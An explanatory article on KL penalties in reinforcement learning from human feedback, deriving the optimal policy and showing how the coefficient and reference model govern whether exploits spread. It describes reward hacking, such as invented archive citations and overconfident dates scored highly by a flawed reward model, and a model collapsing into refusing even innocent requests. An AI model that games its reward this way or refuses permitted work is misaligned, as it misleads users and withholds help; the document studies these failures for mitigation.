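# Anchoring reinforcement learning to a demonstration-trained model with a KL penalty

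## What the penalty is and why it is used

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the training score in proportion to how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier, frozen version of the model. That earlier version has usually learned from demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that people wrote or selected to show the behaviour they want. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that developers add the penalty because the reward is at best a proxy for what they want, and training hard on a proxy tends to go wrong. Other remedies have fallen out of use, but Lambert finds the KL penalty in most implementations as of 2026.

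### From demonstrations to a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to say how sure it is. If a user asks when a village church was built, the model should say that the tower probably dates from the 1340s but that the records conflict. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from the internet and is about as likely to continue a question as to answer it.

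A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of each demonstrated response more probable. After training on enough examples about churches, drug doses and election results, the model hedges where the demonstrations hedge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

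Next the developer builds a judge. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and from the rankings they trained a reward model, a second network that outputs a single number for any prompt and response. If people preferred response A to response B for a prompt x, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This gives the reward a definite unit. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

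In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. This early work usually used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy in small steps. Nobody supplies target texts in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

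Users who compare two answers about the church may well prefer a crisp "1342" to a careful paragraph about conflicting records, and most of them cannot check the date. A reward model trained on their choices will then score confident answers higher, including wrong ones. This score is the proxy reward, while the true reward reflects what the developer wants, which here is an honest statement of confidence. Reward exploitation is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. The two rewards can differ even when labelers are careful. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those two.

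### The penalty in numbers and symbols

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a single prompt and only two possible outcomes, a hedged answer and a confident one. The SFT model hedges 80% of the time. After some reinforcement learning the policy hedges 50% of the time. With the policy as P and the SFT model as Q, the divergence is

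0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.19 nats. The two directions give similar values here, but very different ones at the extremes. If the policy stops hedging altogether, the original order gives log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, while the swapped order gives infinity, because a response that the SFT model often produces now has probability zero under the policy.

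The standard penalty takes the policy as the first argument of the KL divergence. As Lambert explains, this direction heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference model has little. It penalizes the policy less for dropping something that the reference model does. In the example, losing the authored behaviour completely incurs a fixed and fairly modest penalty, which depends on how often the SFT model gave confident answers. If it gave them once in a hundred times, the penalty would be 4.6 nats.

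In words, the training objective is the average reward of the policy's responses, minus a coefficient times the policy's divergence from the reference model. In symbols, with π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and β for the coefficient, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the average E runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself produces. The coefficient β is a price, so many units of reward per nat. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the training code estimates the divergence from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token. The penalty therefore falls token by token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

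To see β at work, let the reward model give every confident answer 1 and every hedged answer 0, and compare three policies.

| Share of confident answers | Average reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the SFT model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the even split does best of the three policies. At β = 0.1, the policy that never hedges does best by a wide margin. An exact formula gives the best mixture for any β. The arithmetic in the table does not depend on whether the confident answers are true.

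### Where the method came from

The first models trained this way generated melodies. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules such as staying in key. They drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy, and used a frozen copy of the song-trained network as the prior. They divided the reward by a constant c, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by β. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a reference model fine-tuned on summaries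 that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the three stages to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI, with an optional extra term for pretraining text. Labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Training without it

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Published runs with the penalty coefficient set to zero show both problems.

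*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known collapse. A model trained with a KL coefficient of 0 was asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream. It replied that the conversation could not continue because the user's content violated community standards, then repeatedly said it hoped the user would share something better. It gave the same reply, or a close variant, to nearly every prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer and to some innocent ones. Stern refusals probably scored tolerably on the hostile prompts and then spread to the rest.

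That model was trained with SuperHF, the method Mukobi and colleagues were proposing, rather than with PPO. SuperHF samples 16 answers to a prompt, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains on it by ordinary supervised learning. Its penalty also runs in the opposite direction, from reference model to policy, though this makes no difference at coefficient 0. In a sweep, larger coefficients restored variety and slightly lowered the reward. The result is therefore evidence about training against a reward model in general, and weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

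In an older and cruder case, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. Without the penalty, the model answered quite different passages with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly" and went on to repeat "easily". The classifier rated this 99.97% positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs, and still got gibberish. Evidently the reference model had been supplying not only variety but also information about what English prose looks like, which the classifier had never needed to learn. Jaques and colleagues had measured something similar in their melodies. After training on the music rules alone, their network chose notes with an average probability of about 0.026 under the original song-trained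 model, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would give.

A bug in the work of Ziegler and colleagues is more instructive than any of these. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, yet by the researchers' account the pull toward natural language survived. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The text was still fluent. At the coefficient used in that run, closeness to the reference model protected the quality of the language but did nothing to control the content, which followed the reward.

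The penalty's effect changes gradually with its strength. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL coefficients and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model still predicted that people would prefer the policies' summaries, but people preferred them less and less, until the predictions and people's actual preferences were negatively correlated.

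### The trade that the coefficient may set

β is commonly thought to set the trade-off between control and robustness. Control is how closely the final model's content matches what the demonstrations specified. Robustness is how well the wanted behaviour holds on new prompts, under pressure from users and after further training.

Demonstrations give good control because an author can choose how a hedge is worded and which cases call for one. But during SFT the model always continues text that a person wrote, while in use it continues its own, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. Stiennon and colleagues add that the SFT loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. In the church example, a model could learn the phrase "the records conflict" without learning when records do conflict.

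Reward training works on responses that the model itself produces, including its mistakes, and there is some evidence that it generalises better than SFT. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on a navigation task that replaced absolute directions with relative ones at test time. Under the changed rule, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they moved their Reddit-trained summarisers to news articles, where people rated the models with reward training well above those with SFT alone. However, the two methods did not have equivalent data, because the researchers could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations for SFT.

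A high β may give more control, and a low β more robustness at the risk of exploitation, but the evidence so far does not establish this. Chu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning, not two values of β. Their task also has correct answers, whereas it is harder to score how well judged a hedge is.

Reward training reinforces whatever the reward favours, and makes that behaviour robust. If the judge in the running case prefers confident answers, lowering β will produce a model that is reliably overconfident on new prompts, and the developer loses both control and robustness. If the judge rewards honest hedging, a lower β might improve both. Either way, β does not trade one for the other. The penalty also does not distinguish between kinds of change, since a warmer tone and the loss of every expression of doubt can produce the same divergence.

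A fair test would vary β while holding the demonstrations, reward model and training prompts fixed, and count appropriate hedges on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. If the hypothesis is right, lowering β should make hedging match the demonstrations less closely on familiar questions and stay appropriate more often on unfamiliar ones. If the two counts instead rise and fall together, the quality of the reward matters more than the value of β.

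## Calculating what a given coefficient keeps and gives up

The table for the church example compared only three policies, but a short formula gives the best of all possible policies for any reference model, reward and β. Training would reach this policy if it ran to completion and the model could represent any distribution. A developer can therefore use the formula to work out in advance which authored behaviour a given coefficient preserves.

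### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over possible responses y:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they combine into one. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper distribution,

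π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. Zhang (2026) states the result in this form in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

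In the church example, the hedged answers have weight 0.8 and the confident ones 0.2 · exp(1/β). At β = 1 the confident weight is 0.54, so the best policy answers confidently 40% of the time. Its objective is 0.295, slightly above the even split's 0.28. At β = 0.1 the confident weight is about 4,400, and only roughly one answer in 5,500 is hedged.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as the prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β = 1 the best policy is the reference model's distribution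 of texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a pretrained model, and prompting as another.

The Bayesian reading gives β a fairly concrete meaning. A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, that lead also multiplies the response's odds under the policy by 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.7 to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each supplied that much evidence. But all of the evidence comes from one reward model, so if it overrates crisp dates, that error is counted ten times.

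Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to distinguish specifying the wrong posterior from specifying the right one and failing to reach it. They argue that without a KL term the target distribution itself is bad, because the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

### Responses with equal reward

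For any two responses, Z cancels and leaves

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues build their analysis on this equation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). If A and B earn the same reward, the last term vanishes, and the two responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

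Suppose that the SFT model writes "the records conflict" three times as often as "nobody knows for certain", and that the reward model scores the two phrasings equally. The best policy then keeps the three-to-one ratio at every β, however often it hedges overall. This is good news for people who write demonstrations, because the demonstrations, along with whatever pretraining left behind, still determine the relative frequency of responses that receive equal reward.

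The rule also preserves the reference model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies it to rewards from a program that checks answers and sometimes accepts a wrong one. Among accepted answers, the share of wrong ones stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the coefficient. If the reference model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 5% of the time, one accepted answer in seven is wrong both before and after training. But as β falls toward zero, accepted answers approach 100% of outputs, so the wrong answer's frequency rises from 5% toward 14%.

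Exact ties are common when a checking program awards 1 or 0. A reward model outputs a decimal number, so even two phrasings of the same hedge will rarely score the same. Whether a small difference matters depends on β. A gap of 0.01 shifts the odds between two responses by a negligible 10% or so at β = 0.1, but by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value and calculate that a gap of 0.1 then makes the better-scoring response more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally likely under the demonstration-trained model. At such coefficients the best policy has practically one answer per prompt, and noise in the reward model can determine which one. A low β therefore reduces the demonstrations' influence even where the developer is satisfied with their content.

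GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose, rather than an accident of training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar result for whole problem-solving strategies. The optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the second-best, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. By the formula, a gap of 5.7β is enough to raise the best strategy's share from 25% in the reference model to 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and the KL term only counteracts that pressure.

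### When the policy adopts an exploit

Suppose that the SFT model occasionally backs up a date with an invented reference to the parish archives. It does so once in a thousand answers, and the reward model gives these answers one point more than all others. As before, the arithmetic is the same whether or not the answers are true. With p for the exploit's reference probability and Δ for its reward advantage, the best policy's rate of exploitation is

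p · exp(Δ/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(Δ/β)).

The exploit reaches 50% when p · exp(Δ/β) equals 1 − p, which happens at

β = Δ / ln((1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.001 and Δ = 1, this even point is 1/ln(999), or about 0.145. The table also includes a second exploit, which has the same advantage but appears in only one in a million of the reference model's answers.

| β | Exploitation rate if the reference probability is 1 in 1,000 | Rate if it is 1 in 1,000,000 |
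|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the first exploit from an occasional fault into the policy's normal behaviour. Its frequency changes smoothly with β, but most of the change falls in a narrow range, with a rise from 10% to 90% as β drops from 0.21 to 0.11. The second exploit, which reaches 50% at a β of about 0.072, makes the same rise between 0.086 and 0.062. An exploit that is rarer to begin with needs a lower β to become common, and it does so over a narrower range. A developer who tries coefficients a factor of ten apart could easily see no trace of an exploit at one setting and find it in nearly every output at the next.

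*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the same smoothing for rewards with random errors. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers in its model goes to 0 or 1, depending on how reliable the checker is. With any positive β, the share settles between 0 and 1, though the table shows it can still be 99.8%.

The two columns differ only in the reference model. At β = 0.1, making the exploit a thousand times rarer in the reference model cuts its rate from 96% to 2%, a larger reduction than doubling β would give. It also halves the even point. Improving the demonstrations can therefore protect against the exploit as well as raising the coefficient can, without holding back every other change. The same applies to the authored hedges. If the SFT model hedges 80% of the time and confident answers earn an extra point, the policy is confident in half its answers at β = 0.72. If the SFT model hedges 99% of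 the time, β can fall to 0.22 before that happens.

The example can also include an improvement that the developer wants from reward training. In 5% of its answers, the SFT model explains why the records conflict, and these explanations earn half a point more than ordinary answers, while the exploit earns a full point more. In this example, whether any coefficient gives a good result depends on how often the SFT model, which is the reference model, already produces the exploit. If it does so in one answer in a thousand, no coefficient works well, because the share of explanations peaks at 45%, near β = 0.146, where the exploit already takes 28%. If it does so in one answer in a million, β = 0.1 yields 88% explanations and 0.3% exploitation.

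GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction on a toy problem with two groups of high-scoring outputs. One group earned a reward of 0.75, and the other, which was rarer under the reference model, earned 1. From the rewards and reference probabilities alone, they calculated that the preference should switch to the rarer group as β fell below 0.132. They observed the switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

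*SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, proves a general limit of this type. Let P be the reference model's total probability of earning any reward, and R the largest possible reward. The best policy cannot change the probability of any event by more than (exp(R/β) − 1) · P. For the first exploit at β = 0.2, the limit is 0.147 and the actual change is 0.128. *SAGE* presents the limit as a drawback because correct solutions to hard problems can be as rare as exploits, and the penalty limits both equally.

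These calculations assume that the developer knows p, which varies from prompt to prompt. The same coefficient can therefore permit an exploit on questions about churches and suppress it on questions about drug doses. When an exploit is rare, p is also hard to estimate. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once, a developer must sample about 3,000 responses. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the number is about three million.

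### The scale of the reward

The effect of a value such as β = 0.1 depends on the scale of the reward. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the two appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β = 1 has the same effect that β = 0.1 had before. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because normalizing by Z cancels it.

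Reward scales differ a great deal. In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. In another, which used a reward model for chat, the starting model averaged 10.94 and the best-scoring trained model averaged 15.56. At β = 0.1, the full range of the first reward multiplies a response's odds by e^10, while the gap between the two chat averages would multiply them by e^46. The same coefficient would therefore balance reward against the KL penalty very differently in the two set-ups.

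The spread of the reward is a more useful guide than its range. If the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy's scores follow the same curve shifted up by σ²/β, and its divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²) nats. With σ = 1, a coefficient of 0.5 raises the average score by 2 points with a divergence of 2 nats, and a coefficient of 0.1 raises it by 10 points with a divergence of 50 nats.

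If rewards follow a bell curve, the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues (2022) measured roughly this relation during training, and Korbak and colleagues list it among the regularities that the Bayesian view did not yet explain. The bell curve may be part of the explanation, although the formula compares fully optimized policies rather than stages of training. The formula fails for rewards with heavier tails.

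### Why training ends up somewhere else

The reference model would practically never write a response that scores ten standard deviations above the average. The policy learns only from responses it has sampled, so it cannot jump to such an optimum. Rare exploits are limited in the same way. If the policy stays near the reference and samples 100,000 responses in a run, a one-in-a-million exploit has about a 10% chance of appearing, so the run may contain no exploitation even when the formula predicts 99.8%.

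Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how far training stops short of the policy the formula predicts. They had the language model Qwen3.5-9B choose the next step in two small tasks, one with 8 possible safety tests and one with 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. With so few options, they could estimate the probability of each choice before and after training and compare the changes with the formula's predictions. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. To get this agreement, they had to replace the nominal β with an effective β fitted to the data, which was 3.0 times the nominal value in the first task and 3.5 times in the second. The policy had moved in roughly the predicted direction, but only as far as the formula predicts for a much stronger penalty.

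These factors come from two simplified tasks and eight rounds of training, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. If a factor of three applied to the invented archive references, a nominal β of 0.1 would act like 0.3, and the exploitation rate would be 3% instead of 96%. The developer might attribute the low rate to the coefficient, when most of the protection came from stopping early. More training at the same β could then raise the exploitation rate.

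Training can also overshoot. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. By the equal-reward rule, the two answers should have kept their original proportions. Across several coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. A calculation by Li and colleagues suggests a likely cause. When a policy follows the reward gradient without a penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded responses gains on the other, and this effect weakens only as the policy approaches full reward. Huang and colleagues saw a more damaging version in mathematics training, where accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, both with and without a KL penalty.

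Training also departs from the formula because all prompts share one set of parameters. Li and colleagues studied this effect with 64 multiplication problems, a network of about 100,000 parameters, and a checker that accepted one designated wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Wrong answers initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers, and under the formula this share should not have changed. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems, where that answer was rejected, made it less likely on every problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, with a standard error of 5 points, so an increase is uncertain. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. In a control policy with separate parameters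 for each problem, the share barely depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

Li and colleagues maximised reward without a KL term in these runs, so the numbers do not apply directly to penalised training. The mechanism probably still applies, at least when β is small. It implies that the formula underestimates the danger of exploits that work on most prompts, such as a confident tone, and overestimates the danger of those that work on only one.

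Two procedures with the same optimum can differ in true reward. A developer may periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, and according to the formula, k rounds of this are equivalent to one round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence and found that it held for the proxy reward, but that replacing the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

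## Choosing the reference model

The formula for the best policy includes the reference model but not the model that training starts from. A developer can start the policy from one model and penalize it for diverging from another, and if training runs to completion, only the second model affects the result. The choice of reference model therefore determines what the penalty preserves, and β sets the penalty's strength.

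### Versions of the developer's own model

The usual reference is the SFT model, frozen before any reinforcement learning. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, point out that this departs from classical PPO, where the reference is normally the policy from the previous update. Among the common candidates, only the SFT model has been trained on the authored behaviour. The policy also starts as an exact copy of it, so the penalty begins at zero. The main drawback is the extra compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that every response the policy generates needs an additional pass through the reference model, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

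The pretrained model offers a wider range of responses and suits a developer who wants fluent text and has no demonstrations to preserve, but it is a poor choice for authored content. Suppose the pretrained model hedges in 10% of its answers about churches, and hedged and confident answers earn the same reward. The best policy hedges 10% of the time at every β, even if training began from an SFT model that hedged 80% of the time. A short run would stop somewhere in between, but the penalty would push the policy away from the demonstrated behavior throughout.

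Some developers use a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, as the reference because it is cheaper to run. Cha and Cho argue that distillation keeps common responses and drops rare ones. The policy then seldom samples a dropped response, so it gets few chances to learn from it, and the penalty is very large when it does sample one. In the church example, 5% of the SFT model's answers explained why the records conflict, and reward training at β = 0.1 could raise that share to 88%. If distillation had cut the share to one answer in 100,000, the same reward and β would raise it to only about 0.15%.

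The loss of coverage is hard to notice by reading outputs. Cha and Cho built a toy distribution with eight clusters, a model that covered six of them, and a distilled version that covered four. Distillation lowered the average log-probability that the model gave to samples from the true distribution from −2.01 to −2.96, but the plausibility of the model's own samples barely changed, from −2.272 to −2.270. When they then trained towards a rare cluster, starting from the distilled model gave consistently worse results, and they found the same with the SmolLM2 family of language models. They recommend applying preference training to the larger model and distilling afterwards.

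### Borrowing a stronger model

A reference that ranks responses badly is hard to correct, so a more capable model might seem a better choice. Researchers first tested this mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives, for a preferred response A and a rejected response B,

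−log σ( β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ).

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, an SFT version of Mistral-7B and the Llama-2-based Tulu-2-7B, on 64,000 comparisons. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4's own, correcting for length. Before DPO, the SFT version of Mistral-7B gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. Training it by DPO, with that same SFT model as the reference, raised this to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and 60.5% at β = 0.01.

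They then replaced the reference with a stronger model, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on the same test, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table gives the best score across all the values of β they tried.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
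| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the trained model. Llama-3-70B was by far the best of the four models, yet it was a worse reference for the Mistral model than the Mistral model itself. Tulu scored below its starting point with Mistral-Instruct as its reference, and its output degenerated at low β. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference and the trained model must be similar enough to be compatible. The evidence for this comes from two trained models, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points on about 800 test prompts could easily be chance.

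Much of the Mistral model's improvement with the stronger reference probably came from imitating that reference, Mistral-Instruct. Its best result came at β = 1, a hundred times the best value with itself as reference, and it still scored 18.74 at β = 10. At such high coefficients, DPO mostly teaches the policy to reproduce the reference's relative preferences, and the final score of 20.25 is just under the reference's own. Imitation may be welcome in a general assistant, but a developer who wrote demonstrations of hedging would be importing whatever Mistral-Instruct does when someone asks for a date.

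Later work found a way to get a compatible reference without borrowing one. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train the SFT model once, keep the result as the reference, and then train the original SFT model again on the same comparisons. They show that in DPO the reference sets how much weight each pair gets:

λ = σ( β · log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) − β · log(π(A)/π(B)) ).

When the policy and the reference start out identical, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A reference already trained on the comparisons gives more weight to pairs where it also favors the preferred answer. Across Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B models, using such a reference raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used and 2.6 on a second one. But if users in the comparison data preferred "1342" to a careful paragraph, the reference will have learned that preference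 in the first round of training. The second round then gives those pairs extra weight, so hedging may disappear faster.

### Several references at once

A developer may want the policy to stay close to two models, perhaps one trained on demonstrations of hedging and another trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can average the two models' parameters and use the resulting "soup" as a single reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) credits this method to Chegini and colleagues (2024) and notes that it has no theoretical guarantees. The developer can instead keep the models separate and use a weighted sum of their KL penalties, with weights α_i that sum to 1.

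The paper gives the first exact solution for the second option. The weighted penalties combine into one:

Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ π_i) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / Π_i π_i(y)^α_i ).

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the KL divergence from a single distribution, the weighted geometric mean of the references. The earlier derivation then applies with this mean as the reference.

A geometric mean is very sensitive to small values. If one reference produces an exploit once in a thousand answers and another, equally weighted, produces it once in a million, the combined reference produces it about once in 32,000. With a reward advantage of one point and β = 0.1, the exploitation rate would be 41%, compared with 96% for the first reference alone and 2% for the second. The best policy never produces a response that has zero probability under even one of the references.

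The same arithmetic can nearly eliminate authored wording. Suppose the phrase "the records conflict" appears in 60% of the SFT model's answers and in one in 10,000 of the second reference's. With equal weights, the phrase falls to 1.2% before the reward has any effect. Giving the SFT model 90% of the weight raises that only to 36%. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which would keep the phrase at 30%, but the combined reference then covers everything that any of the models does, including their exploits.

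Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained with several references using an approximate solution. Models from different families could assign the same text log-probabilities that differed by hundreds of nats, so they kept training stable by clipping the second reference's log-probabilities to a band around those of the first. On a small, difficult preference dataset, a Llama model with a Mistral model as its second reference ranked 61% of test pairs correctly with clipping and 45% without, compared with 54% for ordinary DPO. When the second reference was another Llama model, clipping mattered less, and the best result was 56%. So a reference from another family can help more than a related one, but only if something limits how far the references disagree. On general benchmarks, three references beat ordinary DPO by about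 one point on average. The study did not test whether the policy kept any particular behaviour of any reference.

### Fixed and moving references

With a fixed reference, the penalty limits the total distance that the policy can travel. The reference itself earns its average reward and pays no penalty, so any policy with a better objective must satisfy

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) < gain in average reward.

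In the church example, where confident answers earn 1 and hedged answers earn 0, the average reward can rise by at most 0.8. Therefore, at β = 1, a policy that improves the objective stays within 0.8 nats of the SFT model, however long training lasts.

A reference reset replaces the reference with the current policy. The same limit then applies only to the distance from the new reference. The next table shows the example at β = 1, with a reset each time the policy reaches its optimum.

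| Optima reached | Share of hedged answers | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02 | 1.45 |

A developer who watches only the divergence in the training objective sees small, shrinking numbers while the authored behaviour disappears. Their sum, 0.38 nats, also understates the true distance of 1.45 nats.

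Lowering β in steps from 1 to 0.2 against the fixed SFT model would lead to the same five optima, but raising β back to 1 would then return the optimum to 60% hedged answers. After five resets, no coefficient can do that, because even a very large β would only hold the policy at 3%.

Resets also affect behaviour that makes no difference to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues found that training can collapse by accident onto one of two equally rewarded answers. A fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back towards the original mixture, but a reset after the collapse makes the collapsed policy the new reference.

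*Scaling Up RL* (2025) observes that in long training runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. To keep training moving, it resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy from time to time and restarts the optimizer. Resets make sense when the developer wants the model to leave its starting behaviour behind. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), for example, a model gradually learns to reason in a new language, and a reference that still reasons in the old one would hold it back. Performance there fell substantially without the resets and the KL penalty, but they were removed together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

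*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in reinforcement learning, is more cautious. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the divergence grows without limit and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm was designed for a moving reference.

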